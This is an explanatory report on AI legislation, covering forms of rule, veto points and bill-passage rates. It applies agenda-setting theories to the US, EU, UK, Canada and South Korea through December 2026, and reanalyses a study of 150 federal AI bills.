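# Why comprehensive AI legislation stalls and what makes safety rules survive changes of government

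## What comprehensive AI laws are and how they can fail

A comprehensive AI law is a single statute that sets duties for artificial intelligence across many uses, from hiring software to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The European Union and South Korea each have one. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom do not, although legislators in all three have drafted broad bills. Even after passing its law, the EU postponed some of the main duties. Some kinds of safety rule are more likely than others to be made and to outlast the government that made them.

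### Four forms of rule

The broadest kind of AI law is the framework statute, which sets duties for AI across many uses and leaves the details to later rules. The best-known example, the EU's AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Much of what those duties mean in engineering terms depends on documents that other bodies write afterwards.

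Sectoral regulation sets rules for AI field by field, rather than for the technology as a whole. An agency that already governs a field such as medicine or vehicles uses its existing powers to make rules for AI there. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, needed no AI law to regulate software that looks for tumours in scans. It treats the software as a medical device, so the maker has to satisfy the agency much as the maker of a new scanner would.

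A technical standard is a written specification of good practice that the members of a standards body agree on, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems came out in Europe that month. A company may ignore the standard, but one that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Texas has done something similar with a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a company that discovers its own violation of the Texas law through an internal review can escape prosecution if its risk management substantially follows the NIST framework or a recognised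 equivalent.

Executive orders are a fourth, weaker form. A president can use one to tell federal agencies what to do without a vote by the legislature. The order can bind private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it with a new order. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on the day he returned to office in January 2025 and signed a replacement within the week.

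### From draft to enforcement

Many proposed laws never become bills. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). But the government had also sought some powers over AI companies two months earlier, when it proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill already before Parliament. The clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

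In the US Congress, a bill goes to a committee, then to a vote of the whole chamber, then through the same steps in the other chamber. Each step is a veto point, a stage at which a person or body can stop the bill, often by doing nothing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and supporters have to start again. Canada's broad AI bill expired in the same way when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The government returned in June 2026 with separate measures: an AI strategy, a privacy bill and a ban on social media for children under 16 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). One of the new bills, C-34, would require the companies behind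 AI chatbots to act "responsibly", according to *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

A president or governor can then veto a bill the legislature has passed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

State laws also risk preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides them. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. A later bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in June 2026 (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). But by early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier models in Congress, none of which would preempt stronger state laws (*The strongest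 AI bills yet*).

Comprehensive AI laws can also fail after they are enacted, though these failures attract less notice. Lawmakers can delay when duties begin, as the EU has done for high-risk systems. They can repeal or replace a law, as Colorado did with its AI Act in May 2026. They can also narrow it. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people when AI was involved in decisions about them, and to offer an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Without notice, people may not know they have anything to appeal.

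Amendments do not always weaken a law. South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force for six months when amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), an article in the Korean business daily 이데일리, the amendments added support for people at a disadvantage in using AI and had public bodies consider AI products early when buying.

Finally, a law can go unenforced. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The true share may be higher, since some requirements may have been implemented without leaving a public record, but the verified share is low for duties the government had placed on itself. Non-enforcement can also be deliberate. South Korea has focused the first year of its law on guidance instead of penalties, an approach that 심 (2026),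 in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, presents as a possible model for other countries.

### The survival test

Since a rule can fail in so many ways after it passes, "is it still law?" is a poor measure of whether it has survived. A better one has four parts:

1. Is the text in force?
2. Do the duties apply on the date first set?
3. Are they as strong as when the rule passed?
4. Does a funded body enforce them?

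In an invented example, a legislature passes a Fair Screening Act in 2026. From January 2028, any employer that uses AI to sift job applications must tell each applicant and, on request, have a person review the application. The act gives the labour inspectorate twenty new posts to check compliance. In 2027 employers complain that nobody has explained what "uses AI to sift" covers, and the legislature moves the date to 2030. A year later it exempts firms with fewer than 500 staff and lets the others give notice through a line in their website's privacy policy. A new government then leaves the twenty posts out of its budget.

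The act is still law, and a minister can truthfully say that the country regulates AI in hiring, but it meets only the first of the test's four parts. A job applicant rejected by an AI system in 2029 gets no notice and no review, just as if the bill had never passed. If the bill had failed, the gap in the law would be visible, and a later legislator might try to fill it.

A rule can pass the survival test even if it was weak from the start, because the test measures only whether the rule has kept what it started with. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency duty, which operates within an institution's own chain of command, from a right that the affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for the state's own AI systems directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. A rule like that could pass all four parts of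 the test for decades and still give a person with a grievance no basis for going to court.

### How often bills of any kind pass

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. Saying that AI bills "stall" is therefore informative only if AI bills, and broad ones in particular, fail more often than others.

Of the 16,554 bills and joint resolutions introduced in the 118th US Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, 274 became law, or about 1.7 percent. These totals combine the first-year figures in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) with the second-year figures in its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The number of laws was unusually low, as Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports, but the previous Congress passed only 365 laws from 15,234 introductions, about 2.4 percent, according to Brookings'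 *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). A bill introduced today therefore has roughly a one-in-fifty chance of becoming law, compared with a rate of nearly 8 percent in 1987–88 in Brookings' tables.

Most bills that fail do so before a committee reports them to the full chamber. In the 118th Congress, House members introduced 10,556 bills, House committees reported 831, and the House passed 660. The president vetoed only 13 measures in those two years, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. By the House figures, the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in 2026 had already got further than about nine in ten House bills do.

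The base rate needs adjusting in both directions before anyone uses it to judge a framework statute's chances. It overstates the chances of ambitious bills, because many of the bills that pass are tiny. The laws of 2023 include one naming a veterans' clinic in Indian River, Michigan, one for a Marine Corps commemorative coin and one on electronic duck stamps. A bill that would regulate a whole industry surely has worse odds than these. The rate also misses ideas that pass inside other bills. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, used text analysis to find Senate bills whose wording turned up in larger packages such as the annual defence bill. Among bills that had got beyond committee, they found 36 such cases in the Congress of 2017–18 and 102 in that of 2021–22. In the later Congress, 29 percent of the bills that got beyond committee became law on their own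 and another 18 percent did so inside another measure. An AI provision can therefore become law even when the bill that first contained it counts as a failure.

If a hundred bills each had the average chance of passing, and their outcomes were independent, there would be a bit under a one in five chance that all of them failed. So the lack of a federal framework statute on AI is, by itself, weak evidence that Congress is especially resistant to AI law.

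Judging from the states, a bill's breadth may affect its chances of passing more than its subject does. State legislatures considered over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures, according to the Cato Institute. Many of these were narrow. For example, North Dakota made it an offence to stalk someone with an AI-powered robot, and Oregon barred AI agents from using the title of registered nurse. That rate of about one in ten is higher than Congress's, but state legislatures have different rules and calendars, so the fair comparison would be with all the other bills in the same legislatures.

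None of these rates apply to Britain or Canada, where a government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass the bills it prioritizes. Bills there more often stall because a minister decides not to proceed or the session ends early.

### The case for letting a bill stall

Some people make a serious argument that a stalled AI bill is often a good outcome. A statute fixes definitions and thresholds based on what its drafters know at the time, and AI changes faster than legislatures amend laws. Once companies have built compliance departments around the statute's duties and an agency has hired staff to check them, both have reasons to keep even a duty that turns out to do nothing. Gaikwad and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma," a term from the International AI Safety Report: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave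 society exposed. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for states, wants lawmakers to learn before they legislate. Its model act lets companies apply for temporary relief from state rules, partly so that states can find out which rules they need.

If governments wait for more evidence before legislating, that evidence may not arrive by itself. The UK has waited, and its AI Security Institute is one of the world's leading testing bodies. Yet the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. The case for delay seems strongest against detailed instructions on how to build or test a system, which may well be wrong within two years. It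 is much weaker against duties to report incidents or admit outside testers, because those produce the information that advocates of waiting say they want. Durability is not a virtue in every rule, since a bad rule does more harm if it survives a change of government than if it doesn't.

### Status in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal framework statute; three proposals on frontier models in Congress, none of them law | Hashim and colleagues |
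| European Union | AI Act in force and partly applicable; high-risk duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 | European Parliament |
| Canada | No framework statute; the government introduced a narrower bill covering chatbots in June | The Canadian Press |
| United Kingdom | No legislative framework for frontier AI safety; business secretary opposed to a national AI law | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; Constantin |
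| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force, with amendments since July; first year centred on guidance | 이데일리; 심 |

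## How AI safety gains and loses lawmakers' attention

Most bills die in committee. Committees have limited hours for hearings and votes, so a bill needs lawmakers' attention before it can gain their support. Political scientists call this competition for attention agenda-setting. Three theories of agenda-setting are especially useful for AI, though they long predate AI legislation.

### Three theories of political attention

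In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that many people have a solution before they have a problem for it to solve, perhaps because the solution would expand their office or protect their job. He did not think governments usually find a problem and then look for a solution. In passages reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon describes communities of specialists who try out ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, often for years. He compares this to the "primeval soup" in which molecules collided before life began, because most ideas disappear and a few combine and survive.

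Kingdon's policy stream consists of proposals. Those that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them, as Schiff (2023) explains in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think need action, because of a disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme. The politics stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. The streams run mostly independently, but a policy window opens when all three coincide, and someone then has to connect them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*).

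According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, multiple streams theory is meant for situations in which people can see the same problem in more than one way. AI qualifies, since people can see the same model as a product, a strategic asset or a hazard. For AI bills, the theory predicts that a frightening incident will achieve little unless a workable draft already exists and the people in office want it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can develop policy options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them.

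Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy barely changes for years and then changes all at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Legislatures can't discuss everything, so they leave most subjects to small communities of specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call a community dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. A monopoly depends on a simple, favourable image of its subject. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage.

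Once outsiders get involved, each change can prompt further change. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and the specialists took over again. But Baumgartner and Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010) that the institutions governments create in such bursts often last for decades. On this theory, AI law should consist of long runs of minor bills and an occasional very large change, most likely after the dominant image of AI shifts from innovation to danger. The theory also implies that campaigners who fail in Congress should try the states, where different people control the agenda.

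The economist Anthony Downs was gloomier. His 1972 article on the environment, much of which a blogger reprinted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), describes five stages of public attention to a problem. At first only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise that a real solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from those who benefit from the status quo. The public then becomes discouraged or bored, and its attention moves to another issue. Finally the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

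Downs thought that public interest rises and then fades mainly for problems with three traits: most people do not suffer from them directly, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. AI only partly fits this description. Only a small minority of people are wrongly arrested after facial recognition errors, and many people benefit from AI products. However, an AI catastrophe would affect everybody, though none has happened yet, and AI is still exciting. Companies keep releasing new models for journalists to write about, so public interest may revive more often than it did for the problems Downs had in mind.

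More hopefully for law, his theory implies that agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this with 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas where activity before and after the peak could be compared, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Five areas is a small sample, and setting up an office doesn't necessarily solve a problem, but the result suggests that safety advocates can gain a lot from a short period of alarm if they use it to create an institution.

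### What the US government noticed before ChatGPT

Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, used Kingdon's theory to study how the US government thought about AI in its early strategies. He analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the government had listed as important on its AI website. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events, statistics and framings they contained.

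Nearly all the documents mentioned ethics. It appeared in 57, against 59 for innovation and 37 for geopolitics. But Schiff found that innovation was the most frequent framing in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The problem the documents raised most often was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Four kinds of solution made up 53 percent of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. The documents did discuss safety, but rarely in terms of the people AI might hurt, and they often tied it to economic or strategic goals.

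The imbalance was especially strong in the problem stream, where nearly 96 percent of the events officials cited concerned things like technical advances, military rivalry or industry adoption. Only ten documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had covered wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. Warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were also rare. Schiff's categories make this a little less clear, because he grouped expert concerns with economics and geopolitics as "traditional." The 96 percent therefore does not measure how completely officials ignored AI safety.

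Much talk of ethics led to few proposals, so what Kingdon calls the policy stream was nearly empty. Schiff suggests that officials could act on problems with an apparent technical fix, such as privacy, while broader reforms went further than American policymakers would accept. Agencies also interpreted general ethical goals through their existing jobs, so the road safety agency worked on vehicle safety and did not address inequality. In 2019 the Commerce Department and NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards should cover ethics, but no clarity about how.

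One person did all the labelling. The documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, so they show what agencies were willing to publish, which may differ a lot from what members of Congress were worried about.

### What gets a legislator to open an email

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a late 2021 experiment in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information, and a control message described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material, registered for the webinar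 or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. Engagement was about the same whether a message emphasised economic competition or social harm, and this held for both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law were more likely to respond.

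A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out. But it does count against the idea that legislators will only listen to arguments about growth or China. If federal strategies neglected harms, a lack of interest among elected politicians was probably not the reason.

State laws from the same period suggest that the economy matters more than the wording of a pitch. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi discusses his study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. States were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation rose. He argues that lawmakers feared blame for policies that the public might think were displacing jobs. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to act, and the party difference was clearest for bills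 that protected consumers. He found no evidence that states were copying one another. But his data end just as ChatGPT arrived, and the jump to over 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 looks more like a burst than a steady climb, even allowing for different counting methods.

### The Senate's AI agenda of 2023–24

By 2023 AI had Congress's attention. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held educational forums for senators and in May 2024 released a bipartisan roadmap, which called for separate bills from committees rather than a comprehensive law. Its backers wanted $32 billion a year for AI work outside defence. According to Axios, the Senate Commerce Committee then had to reschedule its session on AI bills several times.

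Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate in the 2024 election. That December, Schumer said that he and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans had abandoned more than a year of work after the election. Axios described the mood in Congress as having shifted from urgency to a hands-off approach.

The problem stream was clearly present and Schumer was the obvious policy entrepreneur, but the proposals came late. The roadmap appeared 18 months after ChatGPT and only six months before the election, with much of the drafting still to come. By the time the committees were ready, the politics had changed. The simplest reading is that the three streams never coincided, because the policy stream was missing in 2023 and the politics stream was missing by the end of 2024.

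The Future of AI Innovation Act fits this reading less neatly. It would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, an existing testing body within NIST, and it had sponsors in both parties and support from industry. Its Republican co-sponsor, Todd Young, said that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to it. Yet Ted Cruz and a few other Republican senators kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. Cruz saw these measures as extending the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee he tried to replace Young's bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him.

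Baumgartner and Jones explain this better than Kingdon because they expect opponents to fight over a proposal's image. Young presented the bill as a technical measure that companies wanted, while Cruz presented it as Biden's regulation. Baumgartner and colleagues also stress that getting onto the agenda does not guarantee change, since reform often fails when the time comes to decide. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly distinguishes adoption, which happens only when a government selects one idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy. The Senate's effort got onto the agenda but was not adopted.

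The moratorium idea returned in 2025, after Cruz's defeat in committee, as a ban on state AI regulation that the House passed and the Senate removed. The target had changed from federal rules to state ones, but the ban shows how an idea can fail and then return in a new combination.

European politicians already had a bill to amend when general-purpose chatbots alarmed them, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. That is close to what Kingdon would recommend, and some researchers have analysed the Act using his three streams. But *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform*, a study of the EU's approach, tests other explanations, namely global economic competition, the structure of institutions and the preferences of domestic actors. It concludes that all three helped to shape the reform,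 including how the issue reached the agenda. A Commission that worries about foreign competitors and has the power to propose laws may not need to wait for a sudden window.

### The surge of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 several AI researchers resigned and warned the public about the technology's dangers. Public attention rose, and by early December members of Congress had put forward the three frontier-model proposals that Hashim and colleagues counted.

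These warnings affected the problem stream much as ChatGPT had in 2023, though in a different way. Some political scientists define a focusing event as sudden, rare and usually harmful. The resignations hurt nobody, so the autumn's events qualify only under a broader definition, such as the one Schiff used. His documents contained hardly any trace of expert warnings, but the warnings of 2026 had more effect. One possible reason is that they came from insiders who had given up their jobs. Another is that AI had become much more capable, and the public could see this.

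The policy stream was also stronger than in 2023. The eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer predated the surge, and Congress had several years of drafts to draw on. The politics stream was weak, since none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Senate's vote against the ban on state rules showed that senators did not want to stop the states from regulating AI, but not that they wanted to regulate it themselves.

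The calendar also makes this harder, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with new members, as Young planned to do after 2024. They will have texts already written, but the public may no longer be paying attention.

### What voters want and what they vote on

AI legislation stalls despite public support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, and support was highest in China, the UK and the US. Left–right ideology made no significant difference to support.

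The researchers then showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly 56 percent to 44. People also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large. People preferred safety in every country, although in China the difference was not statistically significant. Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

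People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. Legislators mostly come from this group and spend much of their time with it, so they may underestimate how cautious their voters are.

But someone can strongly agree that AI needs regulation and still choose a candidate based entirely on rents or hospital waiting times. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and a common measure is Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Economic conditions are a perennial concern in the answers, while most other issues rise and fall. The survey experiment cannot show whether anyone will vote against a senator for ignoring AI, because participants chose between AI proposals, not between AI and other issues.

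Even strong public concern about AI may produce more discussion than legislation. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that public priorities affect government most where action is easy and least where many people have to agree. A committee chair can call a hearing almost at will, but a bill has to get past every veto point to become law. A surge in concern about AI should therefore produce hearings, forums and new bills long before it produces a law. That was the sequence in 2023 and 2024, and it has been so far in 2026.

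### What would count against these theories

A theory of why bills pass is useful only if it can predict which ones will. Explaining outcomes afterward is a weak test, because it is easy to find a policy window for any law that passed and a missing stream for any bill that died. Predicting failure is also a weak test, because most bills fail.

To test the multiple streams theory fairly, researchers would need to rate each stream before the vote, using rules they had fixed in advance. The rules might require a particular level of concern in a particular poll, a complete draft, and public support from the relevant committee chairs. Evidence against the theory would be that major AI laws often passed with one stream absent, or that bills with all three did no better than others. The Future of AI Innovation Act seems to have had all three and still not passed. A defender could reply that the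 politics stream was not ready because a few senators objected, but if a few objections are enough to make a stream "missing", defenders can explain away any failure.

Baumgartner and Jones have done more to test their theory, punctuated equilibrium. With colleagues, they collected annual changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If governments adjusted smoothly to events, the changes should form a bell curve. Instead, there were many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. The researchers also said they would question whether the theory applies to budgets if bursts of change were absent at some levels of the budget or in some periods. A similar test for AI would involve counting the legal duties on AI companies in each US state every year. A run of moderate annual increases would be evidence against the theory. Bursts would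 support it only partly, because something other than a change in AI's image could have caused them.

Downs's cycle fits the EU poorly, because the Commission proposed a broad AI law before the general public was alarmed. If the surge of autumn 2026 in the United States follows his pattern, attention should fall during 2027 as people realise the drawbacks of strict rules, even if Congress has solved nothing. If people stayed concerned through a long public argument about those drawbacks, that would be evidence against him. But Downs allowed for occasional revivals of attention, and another resignation or a startling new model could cause one at any time. For a fair test, a researcher would have to decide now how long attention can stay high and still count as a revival.

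## Where AI bills die before they become law

A bill that has won lawmakers' attention still needs the consent of everyone who can stop it. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) built on this fact a theory that covers presidents, parliaments and coalition governments.

### Veto players

Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before a policy can change. A veto point is a stage in the process where a change can be blocked. The United States has three veto players at the federal level, the House, the Senate and the president. In a coalition government, each party is a veto player. A British government with a majority is the only veto player in its system, because its own MPs normally vote with it and the House of Lords can only delay most bills.

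Policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players rises, as their preferences move further apart, and as each player becomes more united internally. A divided chamber can form several different majorities, so it might accept more deals than a disciplined chamber that accepts only what its dominant group wants.

Suppose we rate the strictness of AI law from 0 to 10, and current law sits at 2. The House wants 8 and the Senate wants 3, and each will accept any change that brings the law closer to its own preference. The House would accept anything above 2, but the Senate only something between 2 and 4, so a deal has to fall in that range. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that could defeat the status quo its winset. If a president who wants 1 can veto the bill, he will accept only changes that weaken the law, so the winset is empty and the law stays at 2. If he wanted 3, as the Senate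 does, his veto would make no difference. We can therefore predict little from the number of veto players without knowing what each one wants.

Tsebelis does not claim that stable policy is good or bad, since whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo. Supporters of AI safety rules want a system that can change quickly before a law passes and a stable one afterward, and the players who can block the law can also block its repeal.

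### Why likely steps can make an unlikely law

Suppose a bill must pass five stages, such as a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then the president's signature, with a 70 percent chance at each. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The bill will probably fail even though it is likely to pass each stage. Removing one stage raises its chance to about 24 percent.

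In practice, a bill's chances at different stages are related. The same election shapes both chambers, and a party leader who wants a bill can help it at several points. Committees also tend to approve bills they expect the full chamber to pass, so a bill that has cleared committee has better odds on the floor than the average bill.

Suppose half of all bills have strong backing and a 95 percent chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half have weak backing and a 45 percent chance. A bill picked at random has a 70 percent chance of passing the first stage and about a 40 percent chance of passing all five. Removing a stage raises the overall chance only to about 43 percent. If AI bills mostly fail for a shared reason, such as leaders who do not want them, streamlining the procedure will help much less than multiplying the average chance at each stage implies.

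What happens at one stage can also hurt a bill's chances at another. A slow committee leaves too little time for the floor. A sponsor may add a clause to win over one chamber and lose the other as a result, which has happened repeatedly with clauses that override state law.

### What happened to 150 AI bills in Congress

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, appeared at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They collected 150 federal AI bills from Congress's official website, covering 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by how far each had got. Committees had stalled 89 of them, or 59.3 percent. Another 26 had seen no action after introduction, 13 were waiting on a chamber's calendar and 14 had expired. Congress had declined one and passed three, none of them about AI safety.

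The study is best known for finding that only 4.23 percent of AI bills reached a terminal outcome, against 6.25 percent of all bills. A later paper, *Position*, repeats the 4.23 percent, but that figure does not follow from the study's counts. The researchers define the rate as passed and declined bills divided by all proposed bills, which gives 4 out of 150, or 2.7 percent. The counts for the separate outcomes add up to only 146, but dividing by 146 also gives 2.7 percent.

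Among fractions with a denominator of 150 or less, only 3/71 and 6/142 round to 4.23 percent. There are 142 unfinished bills, so the researchers may have divided by that number instead of the total. But that would not match their own definition, and only four bills finished, not six. Alternatively, they may have used an earlier or smaller dataset with 71 bills. Until somebody resolves this, 2.7 percent is the better figure for terminal outcomes and 2 percent for bills passed.

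The correction removes most of the contrast with other bills. About one in fifty bills generally becomes law, so 150 bills should produce three laws, and these produced three. The 6.25 percent for all bills is also hard to reconcile with that general rate, because Congress rarely votes a bill down. Some of the AI bills were also still pending. The data stop eight months into a two-year Congress, so a bill "stalled in committee" might have been a few weeks old. The study provides good evidence that most AI bills stop in committee, but little evidence that Congress treats AI worse than other subjects.

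The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each characteristic of a bill changes its odds of stalling. They used twelve characteristics, including topic, chamber, the sponsor's party, whether the bill was bipartisan and the number of sponsors. To limit overfitting, they added a ridge penalty, which pulls the estimates towards zero. They repeated the analysis on 100 resampled versions of the data.

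Only the number of sponsors stood out. Bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027), with the odds of stalling multiplied by about 2.2 for each unit of the variable. The researchers presumably rescaled the variable, because if the unit were a single sponsor, ten extra sponsors would multiply the odds by more than 3,000. Khan and colleagues suggest that a broader coalition means more debate and slower movement through committee.

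There are good reasons to doubt this finding. The researchers say they applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study tests many things at once. With twelve characteristics, the threshold falls from the usual 0.05 to about 0.004. The p-value of 0.027 doesn't meet it unless the researchers had already adjusted that number, and the spread of the other p-values suggests they hadn't. The data are also thin. If "stalled" means every bill without a terminal outcome, the model had only four bills to compare with all the rest, and a test set of 30 bills would contain fewer than one of those four on average.

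Even a solid correlation would not show that sponsors slow a bill down, because a bill that sits in committee longer has more time to collect them. Sponsor numbers are also a poor measure of broad support. In *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, a study of five decades of bills, Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026) found that party sorting was strongest in coalitions of a few dozen members and that the smallest coalitions were the most bipartisan. A senator with thirty cosponsors may have signed up most of one party. Pereira and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the number of cosponsors matters mainly for whether a committee considers a bill at all, roughly the opposite of what the AI study found.

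A larger study by an overlapping team, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, looks more reliable. Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 AI bills from all fifty states between 2017 and 2026. They modelled separately whether a bill got a floor vote and whether it became law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while support from both parties determined which bills became law. The states enacted AI bills at eight times the federal rate. On this evidence, sponsors should worry more about which committee gets the bill and whether the other party will vote for it than about how many co-sponsors they have.

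Many bills also run out of time. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 measures on labelling AI-generated content: 32 from US states, ten from Congress and the EU's AI Act. Seven became law, none of them federal. Most of the failed measures died because the legislative session ended.

### Canada: a bill that ran out of time

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act ran out of time after more than two and a half years in Parliament. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The first two parts would have rewritten the privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals in privacy cases.

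The AI part would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, keep records, publish a plain description of each system and tell the minister about serious harm. Fines could have reached 3 percent of a company's global revenue, and 5 percent for the worst offences. The bill left the cabinet to define "high-impact" later, in regulations.

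Critics objected that the government had not held a public consultation on the AI part before tabling it. They also pointed out that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing whom it covered. The official in charge of enforcement would work within the industry ministry, which was also responsible for promoting Canadian AI companies. The bill also exempted federal government institutions, even though they make some of the decisions that people most wanted to challenge, such as those on immigration.

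The government's case for leaving out the details was that regulations are quicker to amend than statutes. A list written in June 2022 would also have predated ChatGPT. But when a bill leaves out its central definition, legislators have to trust future ministers, and companies have to accept large fines for breaking rules that nobody has written yet. In autumn 2023 Champagne tried to fix this with amendments that named seven classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models. Witnesses then had to comment on a bill that was still changing.

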